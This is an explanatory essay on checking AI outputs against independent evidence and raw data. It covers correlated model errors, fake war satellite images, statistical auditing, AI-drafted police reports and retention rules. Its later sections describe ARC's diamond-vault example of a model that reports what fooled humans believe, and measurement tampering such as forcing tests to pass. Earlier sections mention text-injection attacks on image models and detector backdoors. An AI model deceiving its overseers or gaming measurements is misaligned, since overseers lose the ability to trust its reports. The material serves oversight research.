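Suppose the inspectorate runs a second detector on the hall's frames, and each detector misses 5 per cent of the frames that show a person. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, of those frames. If the second misses 60 per cent of the frames the first missed, both miss 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 per cent. In 10,000 frames that show a person, both detectors would then miss 300 instead of 25.

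To get even this benefit, the inspector must look at every frame that either detector flags. If each detector raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the camera's 720 nightly frames, there may be about 14 false alarms a night instead of seven.

Adding more detectors of the same kind hardly helps. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, express this as an effective number of models,

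M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ),

where M is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their failures. In the example ρ is about 0.58, so the two detectors are worth 1.3 independent ones. A hundred detectors with the same correlation would be worth 1.7.

Choi and colleagues measured ρ for models that outline polyps, brain tumours, a heart chamber and parts of the eye. They built the models on 11 public image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into numbers for further processing, and counted roughly the worst-scoring third of outlines as failures. Depending on the task, four models with different encoders were equivalent to between 1.56 and 2.92 independent ones. Models that shared an encoder were much more alike, so a hospital that buys two products built on the same public encoder may gain little from the second. Retraining the encoders for the task narrowed this difference,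 but sometimes made models with different encoders more alike.

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) found a similar pattern in 17 models that answer questions about pictures. The models came from eight families but were equivalent to only about three independent voters. The correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them, so choosing a different family helped only a little. In 2.5 per cent of the questions in one test, the majority outvoted a correct answer from the best model. Giving each family a single vote recovered about a quarter of those answers but slightly reduced accuracy on easier questions.

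Language models often make the same errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. (This 60 per cent measures how often the wrong answers matched, not how often both models failed, so it is different from the 60 per cent in the detector example.) Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time when both were wrong. An inspector therefore can't assume that models with different brand names are actually different.

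More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They had to correct for the fact that good models agree mostly because both are right. In the simplest case, two independent models that are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82 per cent of them, since both are right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent. If they actually agree on 94 per cent, their similarity beyond chance is

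(0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67.

A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Both papers tested models much less capable than those of late 2026, so the exact figures may have changed. If the trend has continued, today's models make fewer errors, but a larger proportion of those errors are shared between models.

### Voting or raising an alarm

A majority vote can discard a correct answer that one of the models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, so about nine out of ten of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly. An inspector who checked every question on which the models disagreed would have had a chance to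 catch those errors. With 15 models, though, there would also be many disagreements on questions that the majority had answered correctly.

The choice of rule also determines which errors remain. *HalluCXR* (2026) asked six models for findings on chest X-rays. When it accepted any finding that at least one model mentioned, the rate of invented findings was 32.9 per cent and the rate of missed ones was 12.4 per cent. Requiring three models to agree cut the first rate to 5.4 per cent but raised the second to 53 per cent. A majority vote would be the wrong rule for the hall, where a missed intruder matters more than a false alarm.

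Second models are more useful against errors that are specific to one model. *PSF-Med* (2026) rephrased questions about medical images and recorded when each model changed its answer. These changes had an average correlation of 0.07 between models, although one pair reached 0.43. A second model therefore has a good chance of exposing an error caused by the wording of a question, but errors caused by the image are harder to expose because both models receive the same image.

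### Two models on one image, or one model on two

In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the shared image is corrupted. They wrote faint text on photographs of skin lesions, such as "benign lesion, no malignancy" on a picture of a cancer. One part of their system found the five most similar photographs in a reference collection and took the majority diagnosis. The other part, a model that handles images and text, examined the photograph and the search results.

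When the software cropped the photograph to the lesion before searching, both parts gave the same wrong answer in 55 per cent of cases. When it searched with the whole photograph, they did so in 35 per cent, because shrinking the picture had made the text too small for the search to read. Cropping preserved the attack by keeping the text readable, even though focusing on the important area seems sensible.

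Comparing the two answers could not reveal these failures, because two wrong answers always match when the only choices are "cancer" and "not cancer". When at least one part was wrong, disagreement exposed the error in 29 per cent of cases with cropping and 57 per cent without. The second part saw the first one's search results, so the two were not fully separate, and the image-and-text models were small. But any two models that answer yes or no will match when both are wrong.

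A second camera helps with different problems from a second model:

| What went wrong in the hall | Second model, same camera | Second camera, same model |
|---|---|---|
| A printed photograph covers one lens | Both models read the false scene | The other camera films the real hall |
| Noise hides a dim figure in one camera's frames | Neither model can recover what the frame lacks | The other camera may have a better view |
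| An intruder wears a pattern designed to fool the model | The second model may see the intruder, unless the pattern fools both | The model may miss the intruder in both views |
| The model has a backdoor | A model from another supplier may report the intruder | The backdoor can affect both results |

The inspectorate could use two cameras and two models, but a different kind of sensor may be cheaper and better. A switch on the door registers an opening whatever the visitor is wearing, and its signal doesn't need a trained model to interpret it. The host would have to defeat the switch separately. But the camera and the switch may share a clock, a power supply or a network cable, and an attack on any of those could affect both.

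### The radar in Qatar

Several companies and governments photograph the same places from space, so analysts can often compare independent sources. They had many opportunities to do so during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026. Soon after it started, the *Tehran Times*, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite images that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after its destruction. The second image was an AI-generated fake. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that it got millions of views.

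Fact-checkers exposed the fake mainly by finding the original image. DW's *Fact check* (2026) matched the "before" image to a Google Earth picture from 10 February 2025, which showed an American naval base in Bahrain, not Qatar. The cars in the "after" image stood in the same places as in that picture, taken a year earlier. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, also noticed buildings in the "after" image that were missing from the "before" image. Google's detection tool found SynthID, an invisible watermark that the company's AI tools add to pictures.

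However, the radar in Qatar really had been hit. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* describes genuine satellite images from Planet Labs that showed damage to at least one of the radar's three faces. ABC News (2026) dates the satellite imagery of the damage to 3 March. In April, The Aviationist (2026) reported that newly published photographs seemed to show more damage than the satellite images had. The base in Bahrain had also been damaged, though not in the way the fake showed.

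Anyone who concluded from the exposed fake that the radar was intact would therefore have been wrong. A forged picture is no evidence for an event and hardly any evidence against it, because forgers often depict events that have happened or that people expect. Analysts needed genuine images to find out what Iran had hit. Ynet's *First the radars, then the rest* (2026) reports that by October an Associated Press investigation had used such images to document more than 115 strikes on 26 sites.

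### What a second image can establish

Archived images can expose a fake by showing what a place looked like before. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, exposed another fake of the Qatar radar by showing that the real building looked quite different in satellite images. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* used the same method on a picture that matched no American base in Kuwait. But an archive can't show whether something happened yesterday, so if a forger adds a crater to a genuine image, the rest of the image will still match and the comparison won't reveal whether the crater is real.

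A recent image from another provider can show whether a picture is fake. When pictures of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger appeared online, the satellite company Vantor used its own images to help confirm that they were fake. A second image can also show that people have misinterpreted a genuine recording. A video from Bahrain showed a drone hitting a large white dome, which many people took for a missile-defence radar. Analysts who studied Planet Labs images concluded that the damaged domes had housed satellite communications equipment.

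An analyst can also check an image against the satellite's orbit and the sun's position. Satellite paths are predictable, so if the image is labelled with a satellite and a time, the analyst can calculate whether that satellite had the place in view. The sun's position at that time determines how long the shadows should be. With the sun 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre tower casts a 10-metre shadow on level ground, and at 30 degrees the shadow is about 17 metres. These checks can expose a picture with an invented time or place. They are much less likely to expose a small edit to a genuine image, because the orbit and most of the shadows will still be correct.

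Radar satellites send out their own radio pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. They respond to the shape and roughness of surfaces, not to colour. A collapsed roof may therefore show up in a radar image, while scorch marks may not. A forger who has altered an ordinary photograph would also have to produce a matching radar image if someone checked for one.

All these comparisons depend on access to data from other sensors. According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data site, analysts checked damage in Ukraine in 2022 with images from Maxar, Planet and the European Sentinel satellites. In the spring of 2026, Planet withheld its images of the Middle East at the request of the US government, and other companies also restricted access. Governments had a military reason for this, since an enemy can use recent images to choose targets, but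 the restrictions also removed some of the best evidence against fakes.

### Software that looks for fakes

When there is no second image, an analyst may use a model trained to recognise synthetic images. According to datos.gob.es, researchers have detected fake satellite images with more than 90 per cent accuracy under controlled conditions, but these methods are not always reliable on images from the newest generators.

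Even with a detector that is 90 per cent accurate, most flagged images can be genuine when fakes are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images are fake, and the detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of both the fake and the genuine ones. It flags nine fakes and 99 genuine images, so only one flagged image in twelve is fake. DW ran a detector on one of the fakes from the war and got a score of 73 per cent, and it warns readers about false positives.

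Detectors can learn the wrong clues. Geoawesome's *Satellite Deepfakes Need More Than a “Real or Fake” Label* (2026) explains that a model trained on poor fakes may learn to recognise compression marks, warped shapes or patterns specific to one image generator, and then fail when the generator changes. One training collection contains a million real and a million synthetic images, but a large collection doesn't solve this problem if the fakes are too easy to detect.

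Small edits are even harder to detect. In August 2026, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States released a test set of 30 genuine images and 30 altered ones, with a record of exactly which pixels they had changed. They pasted in patches and objects or used a generative model to add new content, and matched the scale so that an added aircraft would fit its runway. The smallest patches measured 16 by 16 pixels, or 0.03 per cent of a one-million-pixel image. The set is too small for training, and the researchers did not use it to rank existing detectors, so it gives no accuracy figure for this kind of edit.

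A watermark such as SynthID is stronger evidence of a fake, but only if the forger's image generator adds one.

### When the provider's own model is at fault

The picture in the *Tehran Times* was fabricated outside the imaging system. Nobody had tampered with a satellite or the software that processed its data, and people could still use the genuine images to refute the fake. The situation is different when the provider's own model makes the error.

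Suppose a provider sharpens its images with a model that draws an intact roof on a damaged building. The error is realistic because Iagaru and colleagues found that the condition of buildings leaves almost no trace in 10-metre satellite images. The provider signs the result, and the signature is valid. The satellite was overhead at the stated time, and the shadows are right because nearly everything in the image is genuine. The image has no AI watermark and no row of cars copied from last year. Comparing it with the archive also appears to confirm the roof, which was intact in last month's picture.

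A provider might also change an image deliberately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) reports that a Dutch company once sold the organisation a doctored image of an air base. Mapping services have blurred military sites for years, but a blur attracts attention, and analysts can look for the same site on another service. A generative model could instead replace a missile silo with an ordinary field. In July 2026 Google Earth let users generate altered pictures of real places, then withdrew the feature after a day of criticism. Google had not altered its own archive, but the author worries that governments could press mapping services to do so.

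Asking a second customer of the same provider won't help, because both have the same picture. An image from another provider may expose the error, unless that company sharpens its images with a similar model trained on similar data. A radar image wouldn't share that fault, but it would help only if it were detailed enough to show the roof. The customer can also ask the first provider for the unsharpened data. Those data may be too coarse to show whether the roof is damaged, but they would at least show that the model added the intact roof.

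## How much checking against the raw data is enough?

If a customer obtained a provider's unsharpened images and examined every one by hand, the model would save no work. Most people who rely on a model's output can check only a small part of it, and whether that is enough depends on what they need to know. A few hundred checks can give a good estimate of how much forest a country has lost, but almost no evidence about whether a particular roof is intact.

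### Correcting an average

Suppose a conservation fund wants to know how much of a large forest has been cleared by loggers. It draws 10,000 satellite tiles at random, and a model marks 20 per cent of them as deforested. The fund then picks 400 of those tiles at random for experts to examine by hand. The experts find that the model missed deforestation in 32 tiles, or 8 per cent, and wrongly reported it in 8 tiles, or 2 per cent. The model's figure for the sample was 6 percentage points too low. The fund adds those 6 points to the model's 20 per cent and estimates that 26 per cent of the forest has been cleared.

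Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method for averages and for several other statistics. For an average, the formula is

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)).

Here f(x) is the model's label for a tile (1 for deforested, 0 for intact), and y is the experts' label. The first sum covers all N tiles, and the second covers only the n tiles the experts checked.

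The difference y − f(x) is 1 in 8 per cent of the checked tiles, −1 in 2 per cent and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06², or 0.0964. The model's own answers have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's random error, is about

√(0.0964/400 + 0.16/10,000) = 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. Using the 400 expert answers alone, the fund would have a standard error of 2.2 points, and it would need about 750 expert answers to get down to 1.6. If it had trusted the model without any checks, it would have reported 20 per cent with a standard error of only 0.4 points, which is very precise and wrong.

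The method doesn't require an accurate model. The true average always equals the model's average plus its average error, and a random sample estimates that average error without bias. A poor model only makes the estimate less precise. If the fund's model had classified each tile by coin toss, the corrected figure would still centre on 26 per cent, but its standard error would be about 3.3 points. The fund would then do better to use the expert answers alone.

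*PPI++* (2023) removes this disadvantage by multiplying the model's answers by a weight λ in both sums. With λ = 1 the formula is unchanged, and with λ = 0 only the expert answers count. The software calculates the weight from the data, so it would give the coin-tossing model a weight near zero. In the forest example the best weight is about 0.77, which reduces the standard error only from 1.6 to 1.5 points. Weighting made more difference in a test on real deforestation data with 1,596 locations. When experts had labelled most of the locations, the original method did worse than the expert answers alone, and the weighted version did better than both.

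### Choosing the tiles and the people who check them

The calculation fails if the supplier can guess which tiles the experts will examine. A dishonest supplier could process those tiles with a better model, or have people correct the answers, so that the sample showed few errors even if the other 9,600 tiles had many. The supplier should therefore deliver all 10,000 answers before the fund draws the 400 tiles. Convenience samples cause the same problem even when the supplier is honest. If the experts check only tiles near roads, they don't learn how the model performs elsewhere.

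The fund also can't simply check a model on the examples it trained on, because a model usually makes fewer errors on those and the check would understate its errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoided this by using half of their 3,192 labelled locations to train the deforestation model and the other half to test it. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses every label for both purposes. It divides the labels into ten groups and trains ten models, each on nine of the groups, so that every labelled location gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on its label. On the same deforestation data, this gave narrower margins of error than either splitting the labels in half or using expert labels alone, so the same precision would require fewer trips into the forest.

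Errors in the experts' answers carry over into the estimate. If the experts overlook one deforested tile in twenty, the estimate will be about 1.3 points too low, and extra checks by the same experts won't fix it. They should label each tile before they see the model's answer, which might influence them. A second model is a poor substitute for the experts because models often share errors, and the calculation counts every shared error as a correct answer. If a second model repeated half of the 32 misses but was otherwise right, the corrected estimate would be 22 per cent instead of 26.

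Experts who examine the raw satellite data can tell whether the model's answer is faithful to that data. But if the satellite recorded too little detail to show thin clearings, the experts can find those clearings only by visiting the forest.

### Five hidden tiles

Suppose a logging company bribes the supplier to mark five particular tiles as intact. The five tiles change the overall share by 0.05 points, far less than the standard error of 1.6. If the fund checks 400 of the 10,000 tiles at random, it has about an 18 per cent chance of examining at least one of the five. It would have to check about 4,500 to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Even if the experts do find one, it will look like the model's 32 ordinary misses. Testing a model for a backdoor is difficult for the same reasons.

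The corrected figure of 26 per cent would still be sound. Prediction-powered inference gives valid conclusions about averages, which may be all a conservation fund needs. But a court deciding whether a particular company cleared a particular tile needs someone to look at the raw data for that tile.

The inspector in the storage hall faces the same problem as the court. Suppose they check a random tenth of the night's 720 frames against the raw data. An intruder who stays for three minutes appears in three frames, so the chance of checking at least one of them is about 27 per cent. The inspector will do better by checking every frame from the minutes around a door-switch signal and spreading the remaining checks at random over the rest of the night. They can still estimate the detector's overall error rate if they weight each checked frame correctly. For example, if they check one in twenty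 of the quiet frames, each one they check counts twenty times.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Sometimes the best label comes from what happens later. If a woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray) looks clear but she develops cancer within two years, her doctors learn, without anyone rereading the scan, that the screening may have missed something.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) used such outcomes in a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, a model first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The model also marked suspicious places on the scans, according to Lund University's account of the trial.

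Screening with AI support found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. The total includes interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, radiologists had 44 per cent fewer readings to do with AI support, and 98.5 per cent of women without cancer correctly got a clear result in both groups. The panel also notes that most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that the extra cancers found with AI were not just harmless growths.

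This trial is much stronger evidence than radiologists' ratings of image quality. Random assignment made the two groups alike, and the researchers judged the screening by who turned out to have cancer. But they tested the model, the radiologists and the reading rule together, so a hospital that let the same software clear low-risk scans without a radiologist could not rely on the trial.

A hospital that installed a newer version of the AI model could not assume that the trial's results still applied. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on stored scans. Version 2.1 gave the top score of 10 to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, the figure barely changed, from 45.0 to 44.5 per cent. The update was probably an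 improvement, but the two versions don't give a score of 10 to the same scans, so a hospital that kept the same reading rule would send different women's scans to a second radiologist. Repeating the trial for every update is impractical because researchers need two years to count the interval cancers.

The trial also measured ordinary screening, with no one trying to deceive the model, so it could not have revealed a backdoor whose trigger was absent from these women's scans.

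A hospital can partly close the gap by sampling the model's live output. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows why it should. On 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services, Google's model found 54.1 per cent of cancers, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first human reader. The researchers then ran the model on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care. They had to recalibrate the score at which it flagged a scan because the new data differed so much from the old.

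Regular sampling can reveal within weeks that a model has started making more errors. Suppose a hospital has radiologists reread 200 random scans each month without seeing the model's answers. If the model normally disagrees with them on 2 per cent of scans, the hospital should expect about four disagreements a month. If the rate rises to 6 per cent, it should expect about twelve, which would rarely happen by chance at the old rate. The hospital should restart the count after every model update, so that good results from the old version don't hide errors in the new one.

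### Police reports from body-camera audio

Checking a model's output later requires the original recording and sometimes the model's first output. American police departments have argued about both since they began using AI to write reports.

The best-known product is Draft One from Axon, the company that dominates the market for police body cameras. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a version of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a report. It doesn't use the video. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, sign a statement that it matches their own recollection, and submit it.

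The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, investigated Draft One in July 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. It found that the draft disappeared once the officer copied the text and closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words came from the model. An Axon product manager told a panel discussion that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because extra copies would cause "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon manager compared the draft to earlier versions of a word-processor document, which officers don't have to keep either. EFF replied that an officer using a word processor is the only author, whereas the model also writes part of a Draft One report.

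The missing draft matters when the report is wrong. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that he is listening. A model might record this as agreement or even a confession. A defence lawyer can find the error by comparing the final report with the recording. But without the draft, the lawyer can't tell whether the model or the officer introduced it, and an officer who lied can blame the software. The department also can't measure how often the model makes such mistakes or how often officers correct them.

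Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes a harmless case from Heber City, Utah, where report-writing software stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The body camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Because the words were in the audio, a transcript alone might not have explained the error, but anyone who played the recording would have recognised a film. If a crime drama had been playing instead, the false detail might have been believable.

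California responded with SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 524* requires police to name the AI program in the report and to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report. They must also keep a record of who used the program and which footage it processed. The section does not itself require them to keep that footage. If a department deletes the recording under another rule while the report remains on file, a lawyer can still compare the report with the draft, but not the draft with what people said. EFF noted when the governor signed the law that Draft One, in its existing form, could not meet the requirement to keep drafts.

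Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a setting, which the company announced for December 2025, that keeps the original drafts. It is off by default, and the drafts it keeps have limited value as evidence. Officers can type or dictate extra facts before the model writes the draft. Axon logs that they did so but doesn't store what they added. If the draft contains a detail that isn't in the recording, nobody can establish afterwards whether the officer supplied it or the model invented it. A department can also choose to delete each draft automatically along with its recordings, though Axon warns against this where the report has to be kept longer than the recordings.

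The guide also describes ways to make officers read the draft. A department can have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which the officer must remove before submitting. It can also require the officer to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words. Moving words counts as a change, so an officer can meet this requirement without checking any of the draft against the recording.

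### Medical notes without the recording

Some medical software has gone further than Draft One by deleting the raw data. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported on Nabla, whose product used OpenAI's Whisper model to transcribe conversations between doctors and patients. Researchers had found that Whisper's transcripts sometimes included whole sentences that nobody had spoken. Nabla erased the original audio, citing data safety.

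A doctor who reads an AI model's notes on the afternoon of a visit may notice a symptom the patient never mentioned. Once the audio is gone, a different doctor who reads the notes two years later can't check them, and nobody can compare a sample of notes with the recordings. The company could still measure its model's error rate on test recordings, but the model may make more errors in a noisy clinic than it did in the test.

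### What American courts may require

American federal courts have considered whether AI output needs a special rule of evidence. When an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 already requires the party calling the expert to show that the expert's method is reliable. But the rule doesn't cover AI output presented without an expert, as might happen if a police employee who only pressed the button testifies to the result of a face-recognition search.

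The judiciary's advisory committee proposed Rule 707 to apply the same standard to that employee's printout, and published it for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 it decided not to advance the rule. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad, while others disagreed about whether AI evidence should always need an expert. The committee's revised draft covers only AI and would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced the result. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

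Under the explanatory note to this draft, courts should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A company that throws away its raw data would make its evidence harder to use. Courts should also consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, so a trial of an earlier version in another country would count for less.

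None of this is law, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect in any form. The committee planned to consult technology experts in the autumn about whether the rule was needed. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if adopted, the rule would probably not have applied to most AI-written police reports, because it covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

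The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed treating AI statements as hearsay instead. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises his argument that a witness generally can't testify to what another person told them, and that the same restriction could apply to what ChatGPT told them. Courts could then use the existing exceptions to the hearsay rule to help decide which AI statements to admit. The advisory committee had thought the hearsay rule was a poor fit, since the usual remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A lawyer can, however, examine the recording that the AI processed, if it still exists.

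### The cost of keeping raw data

Storing raw data often costs less than people expect. At 12 bits per pixel, a raw frame of two million pixels takes up 3 megabytes. The hall's camera takes 720 frames a night, or about 2.2 gigabytes. A year of these frames takes up less than 800 gigabytes and fits on one ordinary disk. If the same camera recorded raw video all day at 30 frames a second, it would fill 7.8 terabytes every day, so its owner would have to compress the video or keep only parts of it. An hour of clear speech audio needs only about 30 megabytes, so storage costs are a weak reason to delete a doctor's recordings.

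Privacy is a much better reason to delete raw recordings. A body camera records the inside of people's homes, often during a crisis, and a recorded medical consultation may include things the patient has told nobody else. Once a recording is deleted, nobody can steal it. Each extra copy also makes it more likely that someone will use the recording for a new purpose, such as training another model.

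A clinic can reduce the danger of keeping recordings without losing all the benefit. It could keep every recording until the patient and doctor have had time to correct the notes, then delete all but a small random sample. The clinic could use the sample to keep measuring the model's average error, but the sample would not help a patient who found an invented symptom two years later, unless it included that patient's recording. For decisions that people can challenge, such as an arrest or a refusal of treatment, the organisation should keep the original data for as long as anyone can rely on the output. It can encrypt the data and give the key to someone outside the organisation, so that opening a recording requires a reason and a second person's consent.

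### Showing that nobody removed a frame

If records are kept in a host's building, the signature on each frame stops the host from altering it, but the host could still delete frame 550 and say that the camera never took it.

A hash-chained log makes deletions visible. For each new frame, the computer calculates

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁, hash(frameᵢ)),

where hᵢ₋₁ is the result from the frame before. Every result therefore depends on all the earlier frames. If the host deletes or replaces frame 550, the result for that frame changes, and so does every result up to h₇₂₀.

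The host could recalculate the chain from frame 550 onwards, so someone else has to hold a copy of the latest result. At 6 a.m. the hall's computer sends h₇₂₀, a string of 32 bytes, to the inspectorate. From then on, the host can't produce a different set of frames that leads to the same string. If the computer sends the latest result every hour, the host has at most an hour to make changes unnoticed.

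The inspector can check one frame without receiving the others. If they ask for frame 550, the host sends that frame and the hashes of all 720, which total only 23 kilobytes. The inspector recalculates the chain and compares the end with the string they received in the morning. A clinic can therefore erase a recording for privacy and keep its hash, and an inspector can still verify the rest of the chain and see where the recording is missing. For very short records, such as a yes or no, the clinic should add a secret random number before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash both answers and see which one matches.

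A chain covers only the data that was entered into it. The hall's camera takes one frame a minute, so a total of 719 frames would be suspicious on a night that should have 720. But a body camera records only when an officer switches it on, so leaving it off creates no gap in the log. To detect missing footage, departments need some other record, such as the times of emergency calls.

The morning string also lets the inspector draw a fair sample. The hall's computer adds the detector's answer for each frame to the same chain, so the host is committed to every frame and every answer before the inspector chooses any. The inspector then draws frame numbers at random and asks for the raw data. The host can no longer change the answers for those frames, and if it refuses to hand over a frame, the inspector knows which minute is missing.

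## What can an overseer conclude from a model's summary?

The hash chain lets the inspector demand the raw data for any minute of the night, but the inspector first needs a reason to ask. On most mornings, they have only the sentence "Nobody entered the hall". An overseer (a person or AI system that judges conduct or events from supplied evidence) often sees only a model's account.

A model's summary can be false even when the model has the right information. A model that closely tracks events in a hall may correctly infer that somebody came in and still report that nobody did, because its training rewarded that answer.

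### A diamond behind a picture

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One model predicts what the cameras will show after any series of actions, such as locking a door, and a planning program chooses the series with the best-looking predicted video. The video will still look excellent if a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens.

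To predict that video correctly in every detail, the model may have to represent the thief and the picture in its internal numbers. ARC calls such information latent knowledge, because the model uses it without putting it in the output. Christiano gives a more ordinary example in a talk that Gerlach summarises in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A model that predicts the next frame of a video may work out the position and speed of every object without being asked for either.

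An engineer could try to extract this knowledge by adding a reporter, a component that reads the model's internal numbers and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People watch many videos and write down their answers, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The engineer wants an honest reporter, which answers from what the model represents about the vault. But training could also produce an imitator, which predicts what the video will show and then what a person who watched it would believe.

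| What happened | What the camera shows | Honest reporter | Imitator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief took it and covered the lens with a picture | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training set contains no covered lenses, both reporters get full marks, so training doesn't favour the honest one. If it contains some that fooled the people who wrote the labels, the imitator scores higher and training favours it. For example, if people mislabel ten of 1,000 videos, the honest reporter matches 990 labels and the imitator matches all 1,000.

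The engineer could stage some thefts with a picture over the lens and label them correctly. This would rule out an imitator that considers only the video, but not one that predicts the beliefs of a person who also knows about the staged thefts. That imitator would still give the wrong answer when a thief used a trick the engineer had never thought of.

### Proposed answers and their weak points

ARC tests ideas by having one researcher propose a training method and another look for a plausible case in which it would produce the imitator. Christiano and colleagues work through several proposals this way.

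One approach is to improve the labels by giving people more sensors, more time and AI assistants that explain what is happening, so that they are fooled less often. However, the model may still detect something that the people and their assistants can't understand, and training would then reward a reporter that imitates well-assisted people.

Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, because an imitator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whereas an honest reporter seems to need only a way to look up the answer. But the look-up may be more complicated than the model of human reasoning. If the AI represents the vault in terms of atoms, or in concepts that no person has, an honest reporter needs a long translation from those concepts into "diamond" and "vault". The translation could grow as the AI becomes more capable, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size.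 A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, since translating a very detailed model of the world may take longer than imitating a person's rough one.

The engineer could also check whether the reporter's answers are consistent. If it places the diamond in the vault and in the thief's van at the same moment, at least one answer must be wrong. But a person who has been fooled can also have consistent beliefs. Someone who thinks the diamond never moved will also think that the van is empty and that there was no reason for the alarm to ring.

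These objections show that a method could fail in the worst case, but not that it would fail on the models companies actually build. A researcher who expects those models to represent simple facts in a simple way can reasonably try the methods anyway. ARC wanted a method that would work however the model represented the world. According to Longterm Wiki, more than three years of research by several groups produced no proposal that passed ARC's test. Christiano argued in his talk that even a partial solution would be very valuable if it covered straightforward cases where there is little doubt about what the model knows.

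### Catching faked measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) addresses a narrower, testable problem. Measurement tampering means making sensors report a good outcome without bringing it about. For example, a programming model tampers if it earns its reward by forcing the tests to pass instead of writing a program that works.

"Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering" introduces four datasets in which each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a hidden right answer. In a small "trusted" part, the measurements are always correct. In the larger "untrusted" part, some examples have good measurements but a bad outcome. The task is to tell these fakes from real successes without seeing any labelled fakes.

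| Collection | What the measurements check | How a fake arises |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault (short programs) | Shine, hardness and a printed description of the contents | Code removes the diamond and alters the checks, or leaves a decoy |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | A bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The AI in the story deceives the auditor |
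| Rewritten texts | Whether the new text has three chosen features | Other instructions add similar features |
| Computer programs | Between five and ten tests | A wrong program happens to pass every test |

For the vault, the researchers used 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted programs. One in ten untrusted programs was a fake and four in ten were real successes, so a fifth of the perfect readings were false.

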